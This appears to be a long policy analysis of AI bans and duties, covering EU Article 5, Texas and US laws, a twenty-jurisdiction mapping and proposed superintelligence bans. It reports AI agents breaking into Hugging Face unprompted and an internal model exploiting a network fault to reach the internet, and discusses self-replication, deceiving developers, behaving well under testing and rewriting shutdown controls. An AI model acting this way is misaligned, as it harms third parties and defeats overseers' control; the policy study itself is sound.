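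A requirement of sole intent is even harder for the state to meet, because one legitimate purpose defeats the claim. The developer of a general image model can point to all the lawful pictures its customers make. But if an app advertises that it can undress photos, the state could use the advertisement as its main evidence. TRAIGA therefore works better against small, single-purpose tools than against the general models that frontier developers sell.

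The Act also protects a company when someone else uses its system in a forbidden way, or when the company discovers a violation through its own testing. The attorney general must give 60 days' notice, and a company that cures the violation within that time avoids a penalty. A violation that cannot be cured can carry a penalty of up to $200,000.

Requiring intent is reasonable because a developer cannot foresee everything that millions of users will do, and a company liable for every misuse could hardly offer a general tool. But the EU's clause on image models addresses the same concern with a test of whether misuse was foreseeable and the safeguards were reasonable. An authority can investigate both questions by testing the product, without having to find evidence of what the developer intended.

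### A ban paired with a duty to remove

The US Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, combines a criminal ban with a duty. The ban covers knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made "digital forgeries" that a reasonable person could not tell from real images. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publication was intended to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

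The ban applies to publishing an image, so someone who makes one and keeps it does not break this law, and neither does the developer of the model. Since 19 May 2026, online platforms that host users' content have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty with the powers it uses against unfair or deceptive business practices.

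The criminal ban and the removal duty solve different problems. A prosecutor has to find the person who posted the image, who may be anonymous or abroad, and a conviction may come long after the image has spread. A victim can request removal without knowing who posted it. The main drawback is that a platform with 48 hours to decide and a penalty for refusing may remove lawful pictures to be safe, and the Act gives the person who posted them no formal way to object. The removal duty has been in force for six months, which is too short to show how often either kind of failure occurs.

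### The bans in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues made the widest count of AI bans in their August 2026 mapping of the EU and 19 countries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They chose jurisdictions that matter to AI governance but host no frontier developer, so the count excludes China and the United States, including both American laws above.

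Five researchers searched for laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026, and accepted only primary texts. An instrument counted if it defined general-purpose AI or a subclass such as generative AI, or if it addressed risks specific to such systems. The researchers found 101 instruments and built 587 records from them. Of these records, 382 described a provision and 205 noted that a jurisdiction had none on a given subject. An AI model helped extract most of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

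The team classified 127 provisions as prohibitions, of which 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome.

About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. The EU, Brazil and Taiwan account for more than half of the use bans. The bans concentrate on manipulation, children's safety and human rights. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

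Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% do not specify who would detect a breach. Among the rest, over half rely on the regulated company or body to monitor itself, and only 14%, or about eight prohibitions, name an outside monitor. Absolute bans, the strictest kind, are the least likely to specify a detection mechanism, with 27 of the 39 specifying none.

These figures somewhat overstate the weakness of absolute bans. Many of these bans are in criminal statutes, which, like laws against burglary, name no monitor and leave detection to victims and the police. The lack of a named monitor is more serious in an ethics charter, which the police do not enforce. The study records only what a text provides for, so it cannot show how often anyone detects a breach.

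The count of 127 also includes rules that are not actually bans. Japan and Taiwan mostly prescribe steps to reduce a harm, and a company that takes those steps has complied even if the harm still occurs. These rules are duties, because a company cannot comply by doing nothing. Australia, India, Israel and the Emirates mostly list what a company "should" avoid, which is advice. Because the team chose its jurisdictions deliberately and left out defence and national security, the percentages describe only this sample.

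### When a use ban works

Bans on uses of AI work best against conduct that the law already treats as wrong. Schwab and colleagues find these bans most concentrated where criminal law or online safety law already prohibited the underlying act, named who was bound and provided a way to enforce the prohibition. A ban on fake intimate images extends a familiar offence, and courts already know what kind of injury to look for. Social scoring has no such history in most of Europe, so an authority would have to decide case by case when an insurer's or landlord's score stops being an ordinary business judgement.

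A ban also needs someone to notice and report breaches. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself online knows what has happened and can prove much of it with a screenshot. But a subliminal technique works only if its target does not notice it, and an employee may never learn that software is rating their mood during video calls. Bans on hidden practices therefore need inspectors, whistleblowers or a duty to keep records, and the mapping suggests that few legislatures have provided for these.

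Finally, the authority must be able to identify the wrongdoer and take action against them. The police departments, employers and schools covered by Article 5 are easy to find, but people who post fake images are often anonymous and hard to locate. The removal duty in the Take It Down Act is valuable because victims can turn to a known company even when the culprit can't be found. Clearview was easy to identify, but it had few assets in Europe that regulators could seize.

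### Why use bans rarely reach a frontier developer

Frontier developers seldom use their models in banned ways themselves. If an employer connects a general-purpose model to its cameras to read workers' emotions, the employer is the obvious offender. The developer supplied a tool with thousands of other purposes, whereas Article 5's ban on emotion inference is aimed at suppliers of systems for that specific purpose. The jurisdictions in the mapping have no frontier developers, so they mostly regulate the employers, platforms and public bodies within their reach.

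Europe has two main exceptions. A developer that runs its own chatbot supplies the system directly, so the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people could apply if the chatbot pushed users towards serious harm. The new clause on sexual images makes a developer responsible for weak safeguards even when a customer writes the prompt. That responsibility depends on what the system can readily produce and how well the developer has protected it, so the clause is a hybrid of a use ban and a conditional ban on supplying the product.

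A use ban adds little protection against catastrophic harm. Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime, and a further offence of using AI to do it is unlikely to deter someone prepared to kill thousands of people. The developer is better placed to prevent the harm because it can test the model and restrict access before the user sees it. Schwab and colleagues likewise point out that an authority can enforce a use ban only after the misconduct has occurred, whereas an evaluator can test for a capability before release. A ban on the capability itself would apply earlier, though it raises other difficulties.

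Use bans also depend on there being a person who misuses the AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no person is known to have told them to attack it. US federal law against computer intrusion punishes intentional access without authorisation, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. A ban with an intent requirement like the one in Texas would fail to cover the incident for the same reason. As agents do more work without step-by-step instructions, more of the harm they cause will have no human wrongdoer whom a use ban could punish.

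### Naming the wrong instead of the technology

Defenders of use bans can reply that such bans remain relevant as AI changes because they prohibit harmful conduct whatever technology is used. Article 5 bans manipulation that causes significant harm, and it does not mention chatbots, training compute or any method of building a model. It applies as readily to a system from 2026 as to one from 2024, whereas a threshold based on training compute can soon go out of date. The most durable bans may be missing from the mapping, which left out general laws on fraud or harassment unless their text extended them to AI. California's case against OpenAI depends on old laws of that kind.

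This is a strong argument for banning familiar wrongs in general terms, but the EU still had to amend Article 5 less than two years after its first bans took effect. Sexual abuse through images was not new in 2026, and according to the amending regulation's preamble, the conduct may already break criminal law. But software now let anyone with a photograph commit it in seconds, and the original list had no ban aimed at the companies supplying that software.

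A well-drafted use ban can therefore still describe the prohibited conduct accurately after its account of who makes that conduct possible has gone out of date. The EU fixed this problem by making suppliers responsible for safeguards that keep up with the state of the art. It could do so because the prohibited result is easy to recognise and testers can check whether a model produces it. Since February 2025, Article 5 has also banned chatbots that slowly manipulate their users, in wording that new models will not make obsolete, but this manipulation is not easy to recognise and testers cannot check whether a model produces it.

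## Bans on dangerous capabilities and on superintelligence

Capability-based bans, which can apply before anyone misuses a model, are rare in binding law. No major jurisdiction has banned superintelligence, which usually means AI that would surpass human cognitive abilities in nearly every field. Several proposals would ban it or the abilities that might lead to it, but none is law as of early December 2026.

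### What the proposals would forbid

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, is the broadest proposal and the least specific. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. They asked governments to agree on international limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but left them to choose the limits. The campaign's examples include uses, such as social scoring and mass surveillance, and capabilities, such as a system's ability to copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation. Governments have announced no such agreement, with less than four weeks left before the deadline.

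The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is far more detailed. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. It combines several restrictions:

- a permanent ban on building or deploying superintelligence
- a ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any one of six "precursor" traits
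- an immediate pause on work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set rules
- after the pause, a charter requirement for any company that builds or sells advanced AI, and federal approval before deployment

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would pause AI with no fixed end date. The pause is a conditional ban, but developers cannot meet the condition because it requires a staffed department, which only the government can provide. If Congress created the department and then refused to fund it, the pause could last for years, even though it is meant to be temporary.

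Individuals who break the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

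Two other American proposals focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced plans in September for a Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban recursively self-improving models, and any model that autonomously rewrites its main goals or its containment and shutdown controls, until federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had given its approval. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the agency would license training and deployment, and independent auditors inside every frontier lab would report directly to it. Employees who disabled safeguards or kill switches would face criminal penalties.

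In November, Casar called a shorter, "skinny bill" against AI self-improvement a priority for the next Congress and thought it might win some Republican votes.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Bills from backbenchers rarely pass without government support. Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which asked in the same week for a much wider law. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), he says that no country's current approach to AI is fit for purpose and calls for a single regulator with enforcement powers. By October, ministers were still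 struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

### The argument for a ban

Supporters of a ban argue first that if humans permanently lost control of an AI system, no court or legislature could correct the mistake, so a country could not learn from it and regulate better next time. According to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned early on that self-improving AI could quickly exceed human oversight. Some people who build frontier models share this fear. ABC News quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, as calling an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

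Irreversibility makes a harm worse, but not more likely. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), the technology writer Ben Lorica puts the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low and prefers to apply existing laws to particular uses of AI. A ban can also cause irreversible harm, such as the death of a patient who needed a drug that AI would have found. Casar himself expects medical breakthroughs from AI. This objection is strong against a ban that stops most progress, but weaker against one limited to systems that could overpower a government, because researchers can look for drugs without such systems.

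Supporters also believe that the danger could arrive before the evidence is complete. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). The Hugging Face intrusion lends this belief some support. The sponsors of the proposed ban point out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). METR's reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk from its models.

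But a legislature that lacks evidence about the danger also lacks evidence about which systems to ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A lack of evidence justifies a pause that the legislature must revisit better than it justifies a permanent ban, since legislators who ban a technology permanently assume that later evidence will never favour building it.

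The last premise is that competing developers will not stop on their own. Sanders and Casar hold this view and cite the companies' own promises as evidence. Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors say that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to honour these promises. A company could reply that its conditions for stopping have not been met. Lorica reports that OpenAI briefly stopped some training this autumn after an internal model exploited a network fault and gained limited access to the internet. That pause let OpenAI repair its safeguards, but a brief pause is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead over rivals indefinitely.

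This premise applies to countries as well as companies. If OpenAI will not stop while Anthropic continues, the United States may not stop while China continues. President Trump told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. A national ban would end the race among American companies, but it would slow superintelligence worldwide only if foreign developers stayed behind or stopped too.

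### Whether the American bill covers existing models

In their summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Their definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

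Under the first part of that definition, the best models of late 2026 plausibly count as superintelligence already. They prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, find unknown flaws in software, write competently on law and medicine, and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. These tasks are a broad range by any ordinary reading, and "match" does not require a model to be better than people at any of them. The summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average adult, a professional or the best expert alive. If it is with an average adult, models from several years ago arguably qualify too.

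News reports describe a higher threshold in the bill as introduced three weeks later. According to Stan, a system must beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. This is closer to what people usually mean by superintelligence, but applying "most" requires a list of tasks, and there is no agreed list. The result also depends on which humans the system is compared with. A model that beats the typical professional at 70 of 100 office tasks, but the best professional at only 30, would meet the threshold by the first comparison and fall well short by the second. A developer could also change the total by choosing different tasks, such as more of the long, open-ended projects at which models are less reliable.

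The phrase "can easily be modified" would widen the definition further. Engineers routinely improve a finished model by training it on a few more examples, giving it software tools or letting it compute for longer before it answers. The summary sets no limit on the cost or skill a modification may require. An ordinary model might therefore become unlawful when somebody publishes a clever way of using it, even though its developer has changed nothing.

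Current models probably do not meet the part of the definition about disempowering humanity. METR agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because their capabilities were limited. But no regulator could safely test directly whether a model can disempower humanity, so it would have to infer this from narrower abilities such as hacking, deception or planning.

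The bill's ban on precursor traits is meant to deal with that, and critics' best argument is against this ban. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, points out that a system needs only one listed trait to be unlawful. One is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. In their press release, the bill's sponsors describe today's models as able to do both. If they are right, the bill would outlaw models that frontier labs have already built.

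Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is compatible with a ban on the few most capable models. A supporter could also accept Schlangen's reading and argue that Congress should stop models that can automate AI research. That position is coherent, but it makes the bill a ban on present technology, with the economic cost of such a ban. Calling it a ban on *superintelligence* hides this from voters.

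### Self-improvement and the coding agent

A ban on recursive self-improvement seems narrower, but developers already use AI to build AI. Lorica asks whether it would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline (the software that prepares data and trains a model) or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results.

Suppose an engineer tells an agent to speed up a training pipeline. The agent rewrites some code, training runs 5% faster, and the engineer approves the change. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, this change has little bearing on whether the model is lawful, because the precursor is a *capacity* to automate or greatly accelerate research. A model with that capacity is unlawful even when a customer uses it only for bookkeeping, while one modest speed-up does not make a model unlawful if it lacks the capacity.

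Khanna's plan would forbid models that recursively self-improve, so whether it covers a given case depends more on what the model does. A single change that a human ordered and approved is hard to call recursive. It is much harder to say whether the term applies if an AI agent designs hundreds of experiments, keeps the best training method and passes it to the team building its successor, and the successor will then do the same. Until Khanna publishes a definition, a company cannot know how much of this work it may delegate to a model.

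Lorica distinguishes a bounded improvement from one that improves the process used to generate further improvements. This helps with extreme cases, since an agent that tidies a customer database would plainly be permitted. But a training pipeline is the process that generates the next model, so a ban built on this distinction would cover an engineer who makes the pipeline 5% faster. To exclude such changes, the law would need to set either a minimum effect or a minimum degree to which the AI works independently of humans.

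The phrase "greatly accelerate" is meant to set a minimum effect. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen thinks people could still debate whether a doubling is "great". The effect is also hard to measure, because a prosecutor would have to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI and prove that hypothetical rate beyond reasonable doubt.

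A rule about independence would be easier to check. It could require a human to approve each experiment or change to a training method, and inspectors could read the approval records. But a company could have an employee approve hundreds of changes a day without understanding them. Khanna's ban on models changing their own containment or shutdown controls avoids much of this problem, because such changes should appear in a company's logs and ordinary research gives a model little reason to make them unprompted.

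Another option is to set conditions on using a model in research. Lorica finds it more practical to require labs to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor, though he doubts that a lab's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals for three to nine months of public deployment first. Ordinary customers do not give a model access to a lab's research tools and training systems, so their use of a chatbot would reveal little about the danger of giving it that access.

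### Measurable precursors

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that defining a ban by the catastrophe it should prevent would make it useless. If a rule forbade whatever causes human extinction, nobody would be left to enforce it by the time it applied. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as humans across most tasks.) The essay recommends banning measurable precursors, as nuclear controls do with quantities of fissile material, and holding companies liable regardless of intent. The precursors it suggests include autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception.

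Training compute is the easiest precursor to measure, and the only one a developer knows before training starts. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. The pause would therefore stop work on a new model of that size, even though the public has used comparable models for years without catastrophe.

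A compute threshold also misses dangerous models, and more of them each year. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and fall below the threshold soon afterwards. A company could also train just under the limit and let the model compute for longer when it answers. The LessWrong essay predicts that companies would quickly learn to do this, since their lawyers would work out what the rules permit and advise them how to stay within them.

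Autonomous replication means that a model can copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human help. This ability is a more direct sign of danger than compute, because people can no longer switch off such a model by closing one data centre. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, splits the ability into smaller tasks, including obtaining money and computing power, copying out the model's weights and staying on the new machine. But companies already pay for coding agents that rent servers and install software, so a ban triggered by these tasks could cover useful products. A ban on replication would also not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, since there is no public evidence that OpenAI's agents copied their own weights.

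A ban on weapons assistance has the clearest connection to mass death. The American bill would treat the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons as a precursor. Uplift depends on who is using the model and what help they could get without it. A model may help a novice far more than a search engine would, but give a trained virologist almost no help. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training obtain such weapons. A ban on models that have the relevant knowledge would cover models like this and many tools for vaccine research. If the ban took safeguards into account, its application would depend on how reliably they work. Neither version would cover a model whose danger lies in hacking or in escaping control.

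Deception, another trait in the bill, is the least useful of these to measure. Almost any language model can bluff at cards or write a convincing lie for a character in a novel. The worrying case is a model that deceives its developer about what it is doing, and such a model might also behave well during the test.

Precursor bans can also discourage testing, and the essay's strict liability would make this problem worse. A developer often discovers a model's abilities only after training it. If possession is a crime, a company that tests thoroughly and finds a forbidden trait has proved its own guilt, while a company that never tests can plead ignorance. The American bill reduces the incentive to avoid testing, because its penalties cover recklessness, and a frontier developer that deliberately avoided testing could well be reckless. The bill would also have the new department supervise the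 removal of dangerous capabilities. Giving companies a period in which to report and remove a forbidden trait without punishment would do more to encourage testing.

### Vagueness

The US Constitution requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and to limit arbitrary enforcement. Courts can declare a law void for vagueness if it fails this test. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes presenting a "serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause was too vague because judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime and guess how much risk it carried.

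The bill defines a precursor as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, which invites a similar challenge. A court would have to predict how a present ability might lead to a machine that nobody has built, and experts disagree about that. Schlangen adds that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. The sponsors' best answer is the list of six traits. If prosecutors were limited to those, a court could examine what a particular model does, which is a more familiar task than forecasting. Even then, "greatly accelerate" would still be hard to apply.

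Businesses usually get less protection from the vagueness doctrine than individuals do. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that economic regulation faces a more lenient test, partly because a company can ask the regulator what a rule means, and that requiring knowledge can make a law less vague. A Department of Artificial Intelligence could publish test methods and answer developers' questions. But a penalty of 20 years in prison calls for a more precise law than a fine does, and requiring only recklessness does less to reduce vagueness than requiring knowledge.

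The essay on LessWrong objects to fuzzy definitions for a different reason. It accepts them in ordinary criminal law, because society can survive a wrong verdict and the threat of prison discourages people from coming close to breaking the law. But it expects an AGI ban to rely on fines, as the EU's bans do, and companies could treat those as a business cost. Sanders and Casar chose prison instead, which should make companies more cautious. It also makes an unclear definition more harmful, because an engineer who guesses wrongly could go to prison.

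A compute threshold largely avoids the problem because a developer can calculate its training compute in advance. Legislators must therefore choose between a clear number that is a poor measure of danger and a description that fits the danger better but that courts may strike down.

### Verification abroad and open-weight models

A ban in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. The American bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, and its sponsors also want export controls. Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", a more modest aim than a joint ban on superintelligence.

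Inspectors could verify some precursors much better than others. A very large training run needs a data centre full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so chip sales, power use and site visits would give inspectors useful evidence. They would find it far harder to tell whether a laboratory was using its chips to serve customers or to let AI agents design the next model. They would need access to the model to check for a capability, and a government might refuse this for fear of espionage. An international limit on compute is therefore more practical than one on self-improvement, even though compute is a flawed measure of danger.

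Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, complicate a ban even within one country. A developer cannot recall the copies after publication or control how people modify them, and users can often remove a model's safeguards cheaply with further training. The phrase "can easily be modified" would therefore affect open-weight developers most, because they would have to consider how others might modify the model years later, whereas a company that keeps its weights private can detect and block some modifications.

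The ban on possession could also make offenders of everyone with a copy of a published model, including universities and small businesses that had downloaded it lawfully, if a regulator decided that the model had a precursor trait. The recklessness requirement would protect those who did not know about the trait, but perhaps not those who kept the model after the regulator announced its decision. The state could more realistically act against websites that distribute the weights and cloud companies that rent out the chips needed to run the largest models. Neither measure would affect a copy on a server abroad, so a capability ban on open-weight models has to be enforced before publication, which for a foreign model requires persuading the foreign government.

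### The suit to halt frontier development

Opponents of frontier AI have also asked a court to halt its development under existing laws. On 12 November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

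The suit avoids waiting for legislation, but it is a more ambitious use of these laws than the attorney general's case against OpenAI, filed four days later. The attorney general can point to a break-in, a victim and statements that OpenAI made about its safeguards, while the nonprofits are asking a judge to stop five companies because of what their future models might do. The executives' warnings help show that activists did not invent the danger, but saying that AI could cause a catastrophe is not an admission that current development is unlawful.

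To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations by holding that staff time spent responding to a practice that threatens an organisation's existing mission can count as such a loss. A group that has diverted staff to frontier AI could use that ruling, but it would still have to link that staff time to each company's conduct.

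The companies may argue that California already chose how to regulate them when it passed SB 53. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the state's supreme court held that plaintiffs cannot use the unfair competition law against conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. The court added that a legislature does not permit something merely by failing to forbid it, so the nonprofits can reply that SB 53 regulates frontier development without approving it. California courts may also decline such claims when deciding them would require the court to settle complex economic policy, and they could well decline a claim seeking to halt frontier AI for that reason.

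A judge willing to grant the order would still have to decide what the companies must stop doing. Which models count as "the most advanced" changes over time, and an order based on that category could forbid a company's next release while allowing a rival outside the case to build the same thing. A court could more easily require particular companies to secure their test environments, because it could examine existing facilities and check whether the companies had complied.

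## Whether rapid change favours duties or bans

The shifting meaning of "the most advanced" models helps explain a common argument, which is that legislatures should regulate a fast-moving technology with duties instead of bans. The argument has three premises:

1. Lawmakers cannot name in advance the dangers that future models will pose.
2. Developers can find those dangers, because they build and test the models before anyone else sees them.
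3. A duty to look for dangers stays valid when the dangers change.

If all three hold, a law that requires developers to look for dangers will keep working, while a list of forbidden uses or abilities will soon omit the most important ones.

Schuett and colleagues defend a more careful version of this argument. They advise governments to start with broad principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and write more specific rules as knowledge grows. Their advice depends on seven assumptions, several of which match the premises above. They also assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest and that regulators lack expertise and information, which is why they want close oversight. The three-premise argument leaves out developers' incentives, and this omission causes many of its problems.

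### A hundredfold in two years

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software work.

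A US Congress sits for two years. If the length of the tasks that AI models can manage keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 100-fold in that time (24 / 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings, and 2^6.7 ≈ 100). The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. On that trend, a bill written around them and taking effect two years later would apply to models that manage tasks of 2,700 hours, or about 16 months of full-time work.

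The doubling time is fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in either direction would put the two-year rise between about 67-fold and 170-fold. The horizons are less certain, since a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time might also change if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

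A hundredfold rise in task length does not imply a hundredfold rise in difficulty, still less in danger. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI barely rose between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling, so today's models will not find another range where longer tasks are barely harder, unless much longer tasks behave differently.

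Benchmarks may also overstate what the models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The hundredfold estimate could still hold, because if both measures doubled at the same rate, a gap of 33 times would delay a given ability by only five doublings, or 18 months. The trend is a stronger objection. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, and if that continues, the delay will keep getting longer.

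The gap probably depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Models are weaker at judgement. In one of METR's new tests, they were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

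This difference is only partly reassuring for legislators. Breaking into a computer is a programming task with a clear test of success, so AI systems' hacking ability should improve at close to the fast rate, while their skill at political manipulation may not. A statute that covers both could therefore become outdated on hacking while its treatment of political manipulation is still accurate.

### Kaplow on precision, Shavell on knowledge

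*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the classic economic account of the choice between precise rules and open standards. Rules cost more to write because someone has to work out the right answer in advance, while standards cost more to apply because companies and courts have to work it out each time. A rule is therefore worth writing when the same kind of conduct comes up often.

Rapid change shortens the life of a rule. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 to apply. The rule is cheaper if it is applied more than 20 times. If each is applied to ten model releases a year, a rule that lasts five years costs 150, against 270 for the standard. If the rule lasts only one year, it costs 110 and the standard costs 70. The theory therefore supports the open wording of a standard for frontier AI, at least until the technology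 settles.

Rapid change does not favour duties over bans, because either can be a rule or a standard. By Kaplow's reasoning, a list of forbidden benchmark scores and a duty to run a fixed list of benchmarks would both become outdated.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) bears more directly on the second premise. It argues that the choice between liability after harm and regulation in advance depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

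The argument for duties relies on the first factor alone. Frontier developers know more about their models than the state does, which favours leaving them free to choose their precautions. But direct control is favoured by two other facts: a catastrophe could cost far more than a company owns, and the victims of a cyberattack may never trace it to a particular model. Running costs matter less, because supervising five to ten companies costs little compared with the harm at stake.

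Shavell (1984) models this tension formally in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. In the model, regulation alone falls short because the regulator knows too little about the risk, and liability alone falls short because companies expect not to pay for all the harm they cause. Using both is generally better than using either alone. On this theory, a developer's superior knowledge is a good reason to make it look for dangers, but not to let it decide alone how to respond to them.

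### Duties go out of date too

The first premise is too strong. California's legislature had thought of autonomous cyberattacks before one happened, and SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face intrusion only because its definition of an incident was already outdated. Lawmakers can often name a danger in general terms but are much worse at predicting the details, such as how large a dangerous model will be or how much damage its first serious failure will do.

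Every enforceable duty contains such details. A law that requires companies to evaluate their models has to specify which companies and which models, and frontier laws mostly do this by training compute. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* traces the threshold of 10^26 operations to President Biden's executive order of 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Revenue thresholds would spare smaller developers most of the work, but by 2030 a compute threshold that legislators meant for a handful of exceptional systems would cover hundreds of fairly ordinary ones.

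The same threshold would miss some dangerous models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, giving the small model much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the legislature removed that clause in March 2026 when it adopted California's wording. This made the state's duties easier to avoid at a time when distillation was becoming more useful.

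Leicht's *A Moving Target* describes the same problem in the history of the EU AI Act. The Act's drafters first concentrated on AI systems built for particular uses, but then powerful general-purpose models arrived. The drafters added compute thresholds and pre-deployment duties, after which developers turned to models that compute for longer when answering and to releasing improvements incrementally. Most of the provisions that became outdated this way were duties.

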